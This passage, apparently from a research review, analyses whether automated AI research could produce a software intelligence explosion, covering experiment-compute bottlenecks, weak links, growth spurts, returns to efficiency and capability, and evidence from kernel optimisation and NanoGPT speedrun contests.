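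λ is the gain from a larger research effort, as before. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the speed of progress by only about 52%.

Whitfill derived the conditions for an explosion in labour efficiency, assuming that λ is the same in both equations.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ + λ is above 1 for both experiments and labour, or φ is above 1 for labour |
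| σ above 1 | φ + λ is above 1 for either experiments or labour |

When σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the slower of the two effective inputs. If that input is experiments, research effort grows in proportion to A_exp, so A_exp improves at a speed proportional to A_exp raised to the power φ + λ. The percentage growth rate of A_exp then rises over time only if φ + λ is above 1. The same reasoning applies if labour is the slower input. For each input, φ + λ is above 1 exactly when returns to research, r, are above 1.

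The alternative condition is that φ is above 1 for labour alone. Whitfill and Wu had already called this fairly implausible, so in practice both inputs need high enough returns.

When research can be directed at the scarce input, strong complementarity no longer rules out an explosion. If research on both inputs has high enough returns, an explosion happens whatever the value of σ. Whitfill wrote that this had changed his view, and that whether labour and experiments are complements matters only if one of them could take off and the other could not.

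### Whether experiments get cheaper along with AI labour

If experiments become more efficient whenever AI labour does, there is effectively only one efficiency and the condition is much easier to meet. One commenter argued that this holds as a first approximation. Most experiments test small changes to existing model designs, so any improvement that makes those designs more efficient to train also makes the experiments more efficient.

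The reply was that experiments mostly involve training models, while automated researchers mostly use inference compute. A technique that lets a trained model generate text with less compute may do nothing for training. Such techniques could help experiments more if research shifts from testing designs to producing data, because models generate much of that data by inference.

Whitfill raised a more serious problem. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, better software may not allow any more of them. The number a company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute, and software that doubles the effective compute for research also doubles it for training. If the company uses that gain to train a more capable model, each experiment near the new frontier takes the same share of research compute as before. A_exp then appears in both the numerator and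 the denominator and cancels out.

The company could avoid this by not advancing its frontier for a while. It would keep its largest model at a fixed level of capability, train it with less and less compute, and run more tests at that level. Whitfill suggested this, and the reader who had proposed the equations agreed that it could work for at least some time. The company would gain efficiency and a larger AI workforce, but it would have to postpone training more capable models. Methods developed at the old size might also work less well at a larger one.

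A company could also get better at learning from small tests. Whitfill and Wu's formula includes a factor for this. If results from a test a thousandth the size of a frontier run are reliable, the company can learn as much as if it had a thousand times more near-frontier experiments. They treat the factor as constant, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens in their model. If research could keep raising the factor, it would act like A_exp and would not cancel.

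Davidson also argues from history that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential. He says that the world can run significantly fewer of them than it could ten years ago, but that algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is decent evidence against an extreme version of the objection but weaker evidence against a milder one, because the number of researchers and total compute grew enormously over the same period and could have hidden the effect of running fewer near-frontier experiments.

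### How much the allocation of effort matters

The forum model applies all research effort to both efficiencies at once. In practice, a researcher working on making experiments more efficient is usually not also working on making AI labour more efficient. The following original calculation therefore splits research effort, with a share s going to experiments and the rest to labour. F^λ becomes (s × F)^λ in the equation for experiments and ((1 − s) × F)^λ in the equation for labour. The calculation assumes that λ is 0.6, ρ is −0.2 and the two inputs start with equal weights.

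| φ for labour | φ for experiments | Share of effort on experiments | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | Research effort stays below 32 times its starting level, and percentage gains shrink |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any fixed share between 0 and 1 | No ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Any fixed share between 0 and 1 | No ceiling, but percentage gains eventually shrink |
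| 0.3 | 0.5 | Any fixed share between 0 and 1 | No ceiling, but percentage gains eventually shrink |

If no research goes into improving experiments, A_exp never changes and the original ceiling remains, which is the situation the compute objection describes. If any fixed positive share of research goes into improving them, A_exp keeps rising and raises the ceiling on research effort with it. A_exp eventually passes every fixed level because φ only slows its growth.

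Progress may not accelerate even if it has no ceiling. In the third row, φ + λ is 1.1 for labour and 0.9 for experiments. AI labour would take off if it were the only input, but research effort can never be more than 32 times the effective supply of experiments. Once experiments are the limit, the percentage growth rate of A_exp is proportional to A_exp raised to the power −0.1, so it falls as A_exp rises. Moving almost all effort to experiments would raise the growth rate at first, but it would still fall, because the share of effort multiplies the rate by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged.

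The same reasoning applies to any number of essential inputs. How research is allocated affects how fast each one improves, but the essential input with the worst returns determines whether progress can keep accelerating.

An outside observer could have trouble telling whether φ is 0.5 or 0.3 until efficiency has improved many times over. Suppose experiments are the bottleneck in both cases and efficiency starts out growing at the same rate. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has doubled if φ is 0.5 and halved if φ is 0.3. The thousandfold gain takes about twice as long when φ is 0.3. In that time, efficiency with φ = 0.5 would have reached infinity in the equations, which means that some physical limit would have stopped it earlier.

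A company does not have to choose the split very precisely. Suppose φ is 0.5 for both inputs, so that an even split is best in the long run. Once the two efficiencies have settled into a steady ratio, a company that puts only 10% of its effort into experiments still increases its total research effort about two-thirds as fast as it would with an even split, starting from the same level. With 1%, the increase is about a quarter as fast. Small shares do well because λ is below 1, which means that the first few researchers on a neglected problem achieve more than the same number added to a crowded one.

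The best split is much more lopsided just after automation. Suppose labour has risen a thousandfold, and equal effort would improve the efficiency of labour or experiments by the same percentage. The company's research effort then grows fastest if about 97% of it goes into making experiments more efficient. An even split gives about four-fifths of that growth rate, and improving only labour efficiency gives about a quarter. As experiments become more plentiful, the best split moves back towards even.

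These results support the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that AI researchers would have a reason to move to the binding input. They also show that companies could benefit even if they misjudged the scarcity. The third premise, that research raises an input's effective supply, has some support from the history of energy, but for experiments it is only an assumption of the model. The fourth premise, that relief is fast enough and covers every essential input, depends on φ and λ for each input. Chan and colleagues report estimates of r that treat software efficiency as a single quantity, so the estimates could be correct on average even if the returns to making experiments more efficient were below 1.

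### Moving chips as well as researchers

A company can also relieve a shortage of experiments by running them on some of the chips that run its AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not cover this choice because its model includes inference compute but not experiment compute. Researchers in the model also cannot choose between pursuing capability and pursuing efficiency, since each advance in AI technology improves both in a fixed relationship. Its author, Karthik Tadepalli, leaves the division of compute among its roles to future research.

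A rough calculation with the CES function suggests that moving chips from AI researchers to experiments would help only modestly. Suppose half of a company's chips run AI researchers and half run experiments, and cheap inference has already raised cognitive labour a thousandfold, so that research runs at 10.4 times its original pace. If the company then moves half of the researchers' chips to experiments, labour falls to 500 times its original level and experiments rise to 1.5 times theirs. Research speeds up to 12.3 times its original pace, which is close to the best any division of these chips could achieve.

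This change would take almost no time compared with inventing a better method, so a company would probably make it first. But giving every chip to experiments would only double the number of experiments, and would leave no chips to run AI researchers. The tenfold increase that raised the pace to 60 would need either many more chips or research that gets much more out of each chip.

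## Whether removing one limit exposes the next

Suppose AI researchers made experiments so cheap that a company could run as many as it liked. Another input would then limit progress, such as training data or the judgement of the few people who still choose research directions. Critics of a fast takeoff expect this to happen repeatedly. Limits shift in this way whenever a process needs several inputs that can't easily replace one another. The effect on takeoff depends on whether progress slows as they shift.

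### Weak links

The economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones, such as many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that activities that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good we get at everything else.

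Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such activities weak links. Their model divides production into tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the tasks are complements (σ < 1). If every task except one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

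(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the formula for the compute ceiling again, with 1 − s as the weight on compute. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by about 2%. Doing a third of the economy's work infinitely well would raise output by 50%. For that same third, the gain would be less than 20% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and output would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

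Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones therefore expects growth to speed up only after automation has reached the vast majority of weak links.

American history gives some support to this view. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks. This is the growth in output that more workers and machines do not explain. Most of it came from extending machines to more tasks, because better machines on a fixed set of tasks would soon have run into weak links.

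The 87% is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also had to use ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, the minimum gap between machines' and workers' yearly improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

The same history also suggests that shifting limits need not stop growth. Automation kept exposing new weak links for seventy years, but growth stayed fairly stable because further automation kept removing them.

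### One bottleneck as an objection to takeoff

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against a runaway takeoff on the grounds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. He borrows an example from Aghion, Jones and Jones in which nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all. The algorithm can then become at most ten times faster.

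Thorstad gives two reasons to expect such bottlenecks in AI. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so some software may already be near its best performance. Hardware depends on mines, factories, equipment and electricity, and it is implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Anyone who predicts a fast and sustained takeoff must therefore assume that AI would overcome every major bottleneck.

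The argument is strongest against the most extreme forecasts, including the takeoffs of minutes, hours or days that Thorstad disputes. It is weaker against a takeoff lasting years, which would leave time to build some factories. A tenfold ceiling would still allow very fast progress, since Aschenbrenner's central guess was a tenfold speed-up.

Thorstad first concludes that bottlenecks would slow growth, but later that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports the second claim only if the last tenth of the work never improves. If AI systems learned to do half of it, the limit on the speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold, and Thorstad does not show that they would fail to learn it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses recent criticism by philosophers and concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable,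 but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably be better at some parts of AI research than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each with its own efficiency, A₁ and A₂. The compute costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency A follows

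1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Both processes start with an efficiency of 2, which makes A equal to 1. At first, AI systems can improve only the second process.

| Stage | A₁ | A₂ | Overall efficiency A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI improves the second process tenfold | 2 | 20 | 1.82 |
| AI improves the second process another tenfold | 2 | 200 | 1.98 |

A cannot exceed 2 unless the first process also improves, no matter how much the second one does. At the start, a 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. After a tenfold gain in A₂, another 1% raises A by only 0.09%, which weakens the feedback loop.

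A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that is already 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency.

They suggest that AI might help most where results are easy to check. For example, a researcher trying to make a trained model run faster can measure its speed straight away. A new model design is much harder to check, since its advantages may appear only in large training runs. AI systems could therefore find ways to run models faster in rapid succession while progress on designing them remained slow.

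The gains from a spurt still help later, provided that AI systems eventually learn to do the hard part too. Suppose they improve the easy part, A₂, from 2 to 20 and then learn to improve the hard part, the first process, also by a factor of ten. The second improvement raises overall efficiency from 1.82 to 10. If A₂ had stayed at 2, it would have raised overall efficiency only from 1 to 1.82.

### More tasks or more work on each task

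People may be the next limit if AI systems can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this case. It assumes that research tasks are complements, and that a fixed number of people can do all of them while AI systems, running on a fixed stock of inference compute, can do only some.

Its author, Karthik Tadepalli, separates two ways AI systems can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

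Standard growth models combine all research labour into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The models imply, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Higher efficiency cannot make up for a lack of capability, because the tasks that only people can do would limit the total research effort. If these tasks make up a share h of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the people could achieve alone.

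| Share of tasks that only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

These ceilings are higher than in Jones and Tonetti's calculation of infinite automation because people move from the tasks that AI systems have taken over to the rest. With a tenth of the tasks left and σ at 0.5, for example, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, which raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. This assumes that a person who used to write code can become equally useful at choosing research directions.

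Higher capability cannot make up for a lack of efficiency either. Suppose a company has enough compute to run the equivalent of 100 researchers. If its AI systems learn to do twice as many tasks, it still has the equivalent of only 100 researchers, now spread over more work. Its total research effort cannot exceed that of its human researchers plus those 100 AI equivalents. Since ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size would make slower and slower progress.

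Tadepalli therefore calculates two separate returns. The efficiency return, r_E, is the same measure as r, applied to the work that AI systems do per unit of compute. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times the ceiling in the table doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A software intelligence explosion happens only if the smaller of the two is above 1, or

min(r_E, r_C) > 1

In this model, AI systems never learn to do every task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the remaining human work shrinks fast enough.

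### What the returns might be

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of staff at leading AI companies. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would take. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI systems can do every task shorter than their horizon and no longer ones. Given the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, each doubling then automates about 60% of the work that only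 people could do before.

About 46% of the growth in the horizon came from better software rather than more compute, and only that part counts towards a software explosion. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the human share of tasks to about two-fifths of its previous level and raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

Both central values are above 1, but all the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges.

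| Returns above 1 | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion happens | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency usually has the lower return is more robust. It holds in 80% of draws, so a shortage of AI labour for the tasks AI systems can do is more likely to prevent an explosion than the tasks they cannot do.

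The rate of efficiency growth also accounts for much of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments are essential, their return must also be above 1, as in the model with separate efficiencies for experiments and AI labour. If the other estimates stayed the same, adding this condition could only reduce the 49%.

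The other estimates might change, because Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. AI companies also used far more compute over this period, which presumably drove some of their progress. Suppose staff count for a third of research input, in line with salaries' share of spending, and compute for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research compute grew at that rate, research input grew by about 1.08 a year in logarithms instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.85. This correction is rough, but it shows that the central estimate could easily be on the other side of the threshold.

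The capability return may also be too high. It assumes that longer tasks are harder, but an expert might need only ten minutes to decide which of five projects to abandon. In the model, that decision would have been automated long ago, even if AI systems were still bad at it.

### Research sectors that help each other

Progress in one field can relieve a shortage in another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips give software researchers more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors that affect one another in this way. In the model, higher output also pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

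An example with two sectors and invented numbers shows how the test works. It leaves out the economic loop.

| | Effect on the speed of software progress | Effect on the speed of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| 1% better hardware | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither sector could keep accelerating by itself, because a 1% improvement in either one speeds up that sector's progress by only 0.7%, and sustained acceleration would require more than 1%.

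Suppose software gets 2% better and hardware gets 1% better. Software progress speeds up by 2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2%, and hardware progress speeds up by 2 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1%. Each speedup is 1.1 times the improvement in its own sector. This multiple is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. Because it is above 1, the two sectors together can keep accelerating.

If better software helped hardware progress by only 0.05%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow down. If it did not help at all, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, the same as for each sector alone.

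In this example, a strong effect in one direction makes up for a weak effect in the other, so hardware can respond slowly to software without stopping the acceleration. This holds only while the percentages in the table stay the same. If software and hardware are strong complements, better hardware helps less once it gets far ahead of software. The eigenvalue can then fall below 1, and the acceleration ends as a growth spurt does.

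Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research but only 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite. This process is broader than a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips can grow, and it is slower than the fastest takeoff forecasts.

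Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's ceiling shows why speed could have this effect. With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the ceiling. If AI labour also quadruples in the same year, the ceiling rises in proportion. But if the human share falls by only a tenth, the ceiling rises by just 23%, and most of the extra AI labour is wasted once research is near the ceiling.

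### How quickly the remaining human work has to shrink

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to simulate future growth, and the results depend heavily on the speed of automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have in private business since 1950, yearly economic growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. The share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by 1.7% a year in the slower scenario and 4% a year in the faster one.

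Both results assume that automation gets arbitrarily close to covering every task. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. But in the slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not people always have to do that 3%. An economy can therefore accelerate for decades before anyone can tell that the remaining human tasks will end the acceleration.

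Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to different views on weak links. Different expectations about the speed of automation also explain some of the gap. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does and so predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

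The difference is even larger for AI research. Tadepalli's central figures imply that better software alone reduces the human share of research tasks by about 69% a year, compared with 4% for the whole economy in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. A reduction of about 28% a year would bring the capability return to 1. Weak links could therefore slow the economy for decades without slowing AI research for long. However, the 69% comes from software and research tasks that METR can set and score, and the rest of a researcher's job may be slower to automate.

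Fast automation also removes only the limits that come from human work, and does not supply experiments or chips. In the simulated draws where only the capability return is above 1, AI systems take over human tasks quickly enough, but progress still slows because efficiency grows too slowly.

Progress can accelerate despite a series of limits if each one takes less time to remove than the one before. Suppose progress stops at a new limit every time efficiency doubles. If AI systems need 12 months to remove the first limit and 20% less time for each limit than for the previous one, they could in principle remove any number of limits within five years. If each limit instead takes 20% longer than the last, the fifth takes about 25 months, and progress keeps slowing even though the systems eventually remove every limit.

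A slow step is less serious if it happens only once. Waiting two years for a chip factory would delay later gains by two years, but acceleration could then resume. If removing each limit required a new three-month training run, however, efficiency could never double more than once every three months. Progress would settle at a sixteenfold gain each year, which is extremely fast but no longer accelerating.

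## Doing the same computation with less compute

The most direct way to ease a chip shortage is to use fewer chips for each job. AI systems already help with this. Since before May 2024, Google's data centres have used a scheduling rule that an AI system discovered. This provides some evidence of how much compute such work saves and how soon the savings run out.

### Four ways to save compute

Chips can often multiply numbers faster than they can fetch them from memory, which leaves much of their capacity idle. A programmer can rewrite a kernel, the low-level code for one calculation, to split a large multiplication into blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. Merging two steps also helps, because the chip no longer has to write the first step's result to slower memory and read it back.

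Hardware also sits idle between jobs. For example, a machine with free processors but no free memory cannot take on more work. A scheduler that matches jobs to machines more carefully therefore lets the same data centre do more work.

A company can reduce inference compute by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by training a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times more training compute.

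A better training method reaches the same performance with fewer calculations. One example is Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training.

| Saving | More AI researchers on the same chips? | More experiments on the same chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | Yes, if the kernel runs during inference | Yes, if the kernel runs during training |
| Less idle hardware | Yes | Yes |
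| Cheaper inference | Yes | Only experiments in which models generate a lot of text |
| Better training methods | Indirectly, if they make a smaller model good enough | Yes |

A company can also use the chips it saves for other work. Suppose half its chips run AI researchers and half run experiments. If inference then needs half as much compute, the company can keep the same number of AI researchers and run 50% more experiments.

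### What AI systems have saved so far

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. It took days to do the kind of kernel work that had taken experts weeks.

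The gains have been larger at companies whose code had probably received less attention. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made its models of atomic forces about four times faster to train and run. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times from AI-written kernels in production, and a drop in development time from weeks to hours. It describes the kernels as competitive with experts' work, which suggests the biggest speedups were over code no expert had tuned.

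*KernelShift* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters. It tested coding agents on kernels for Arm processors and compared the results with several existing collections of code.

| Existing code | Best agent's speed relative to it |
|---|---|
| ncnn, a general neural-network library | 2.74 times |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | 1.95 times |
| SIMD Loops, a set of hand-optimised examples | 1.56 times |
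| KleidiAI, the vendor's own highly tuned kernels | 0.70 times |

The agents easily outperformed the general libraries but were slower than the specialists overall, beating only two of the six vendor kernels. But agents can sometimes beat expert code. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervising agent reorganised a team of other agents whenever their progress stalled. The team wrote a kernel that beat a production kernel from FlashInfer, a library for running language models, with an average speedup of 1.21 times across 47 workloads. Ordinary coding agents had stopped improving well short of the expert versions' performance.

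Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure. According to the summary in Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself*, the model Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup on a research optimisation task, where a skilled person reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. But code that someone can make four times faster in a day has a lot of room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up code that a company has already spent years improving.

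### Contests to train a model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reviewed the first 77 records, set from May 2024 to March 2026, during which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Most of this 31-fold gain came from fairly simple changes, such as adopting a newly released library. Some contributions were deeper, such as the Muon optimizer, which was invented for the contest and later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

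Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, but says they look much like recent human contributions. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents from the 78th record, 85.56 seconds. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but after more than $10,000 of spending, their horizons were $3,000 or less.

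Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents always had four servers available. Still, research that saves compute also uses compute, so a company short of compute for experiments has to use some of it to look for savings. This can easily be worthwhile, since a 1% saving on a billion-dollar training run is worth ten million dollars.

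Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Over about two weeks, two agents made roughly 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods, but when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

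These contests weaken the claim that AI agents can already relieve a compute shortage on their own, at least on problems that people have already worked hard on. They are weaker evidence about later systems, because all the agents ran on models from mid-2026 or earlier and Prime Intellect regards its own result as a lower bound.

### How fast efficiency improves each year

People still lead most of this work, and estimates of its overall speed vary widely. The table includes figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected and others that Karthik Tadepalli used to calibrate *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

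| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, for the same accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Pretraining, with small models | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining, at the frontier | 2.5 times |
| The whole process, including later training | 3.5 times in one estimate, 10 in another |
| Inference, for the same score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) |

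The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Those for the whole training process include what a model learns after pretraining, such as how to reason through a problem before answering, and can also include better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason.

Estimates also differ in what they measure. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year, is in training time on fixed hardware. The number of calculations needed for training has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, according to the estimates that METR cites in its April analysis. Faster kernels and less precise arithmetic account for much of the gap, because they let a chip do more calculations per second without reducing the number required.

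Some methods save little compute on small training runs and a lot on large ones. One study, which Tadepalli uses, retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Without the innovations that depend on scale, the gain was only about 2.6-fold. This weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which the chips are fixed and training runs can no longer grow as they did. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, but he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, over which scale changes little, so their figures would be only slightly too high.

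The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to do this fell by 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute without being 60 times more efficient than the best models of the year before. Prices are an even less reliable guide to efficiency, because the price of a given capability has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year partly through better hardware, changes in pricing and extra training to make inference cheaper.

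Estimates that rely on the training compute of recent models are also weak because outsiders have to guess how much compute companies used. Cunningham and colleagues call the compute figures for models since 2024 uncertain. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind the newest models by more than they did for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than they think.

The choice of estimate can decide whether returns to research, r, exceed the threshold for acceleration, and so whether progress would accelerate or slow down. If total research input, counting both staff and compute, grows about 2.9-fold a year, as in the rough correction to Tadepalli's figures in the previous section, a yearly efficiency gain of 2.5 times implies an r of about 0.85, while 3.5 times implies 1.2 and 10 times implies 2.1.

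### How far the savings could go

Engineers can calculate the limits of improving kernels and scheduling. If a kernel is 50% efficient and a data centre is busy 80% of the time, perfecting both would multiply useful computation by 2.5, which is the limit. Training methods have no such obvious ceiling, and some have already improved by orders of magnitude. Most of the savings will therefore have to come from better training methods if they are to keep a takeoff accelerating for long.

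Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. They suppose that training the first AI systems able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 calculations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

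They then list ways to improve on human learning.

| Improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
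| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

This is a limit on how capable a model could become with a fixed amount of training compute. It does not mean that a company could train today's models with 10^16 times less compute, so it doesn't help much in estimating how little compute an experiment at a given level of capability could take.

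Progress would also stop accelerating long before it reached the limit. In their model, r starts at about 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after a gain of roughly 70-fold if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, which is more favourable than many of the estimates discussed earlier.

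Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty, and note that the total is far larger than any efficiency gain on record. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the largest factor in the table, according to the summary of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). That factor relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a language model's size and its data. Under these laws, a model should train on about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, so by this standard it is far too big for the amount of data it gets. Taken literally, the laws imply that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Researchers derived the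 laws from language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that they may not apply to brains.

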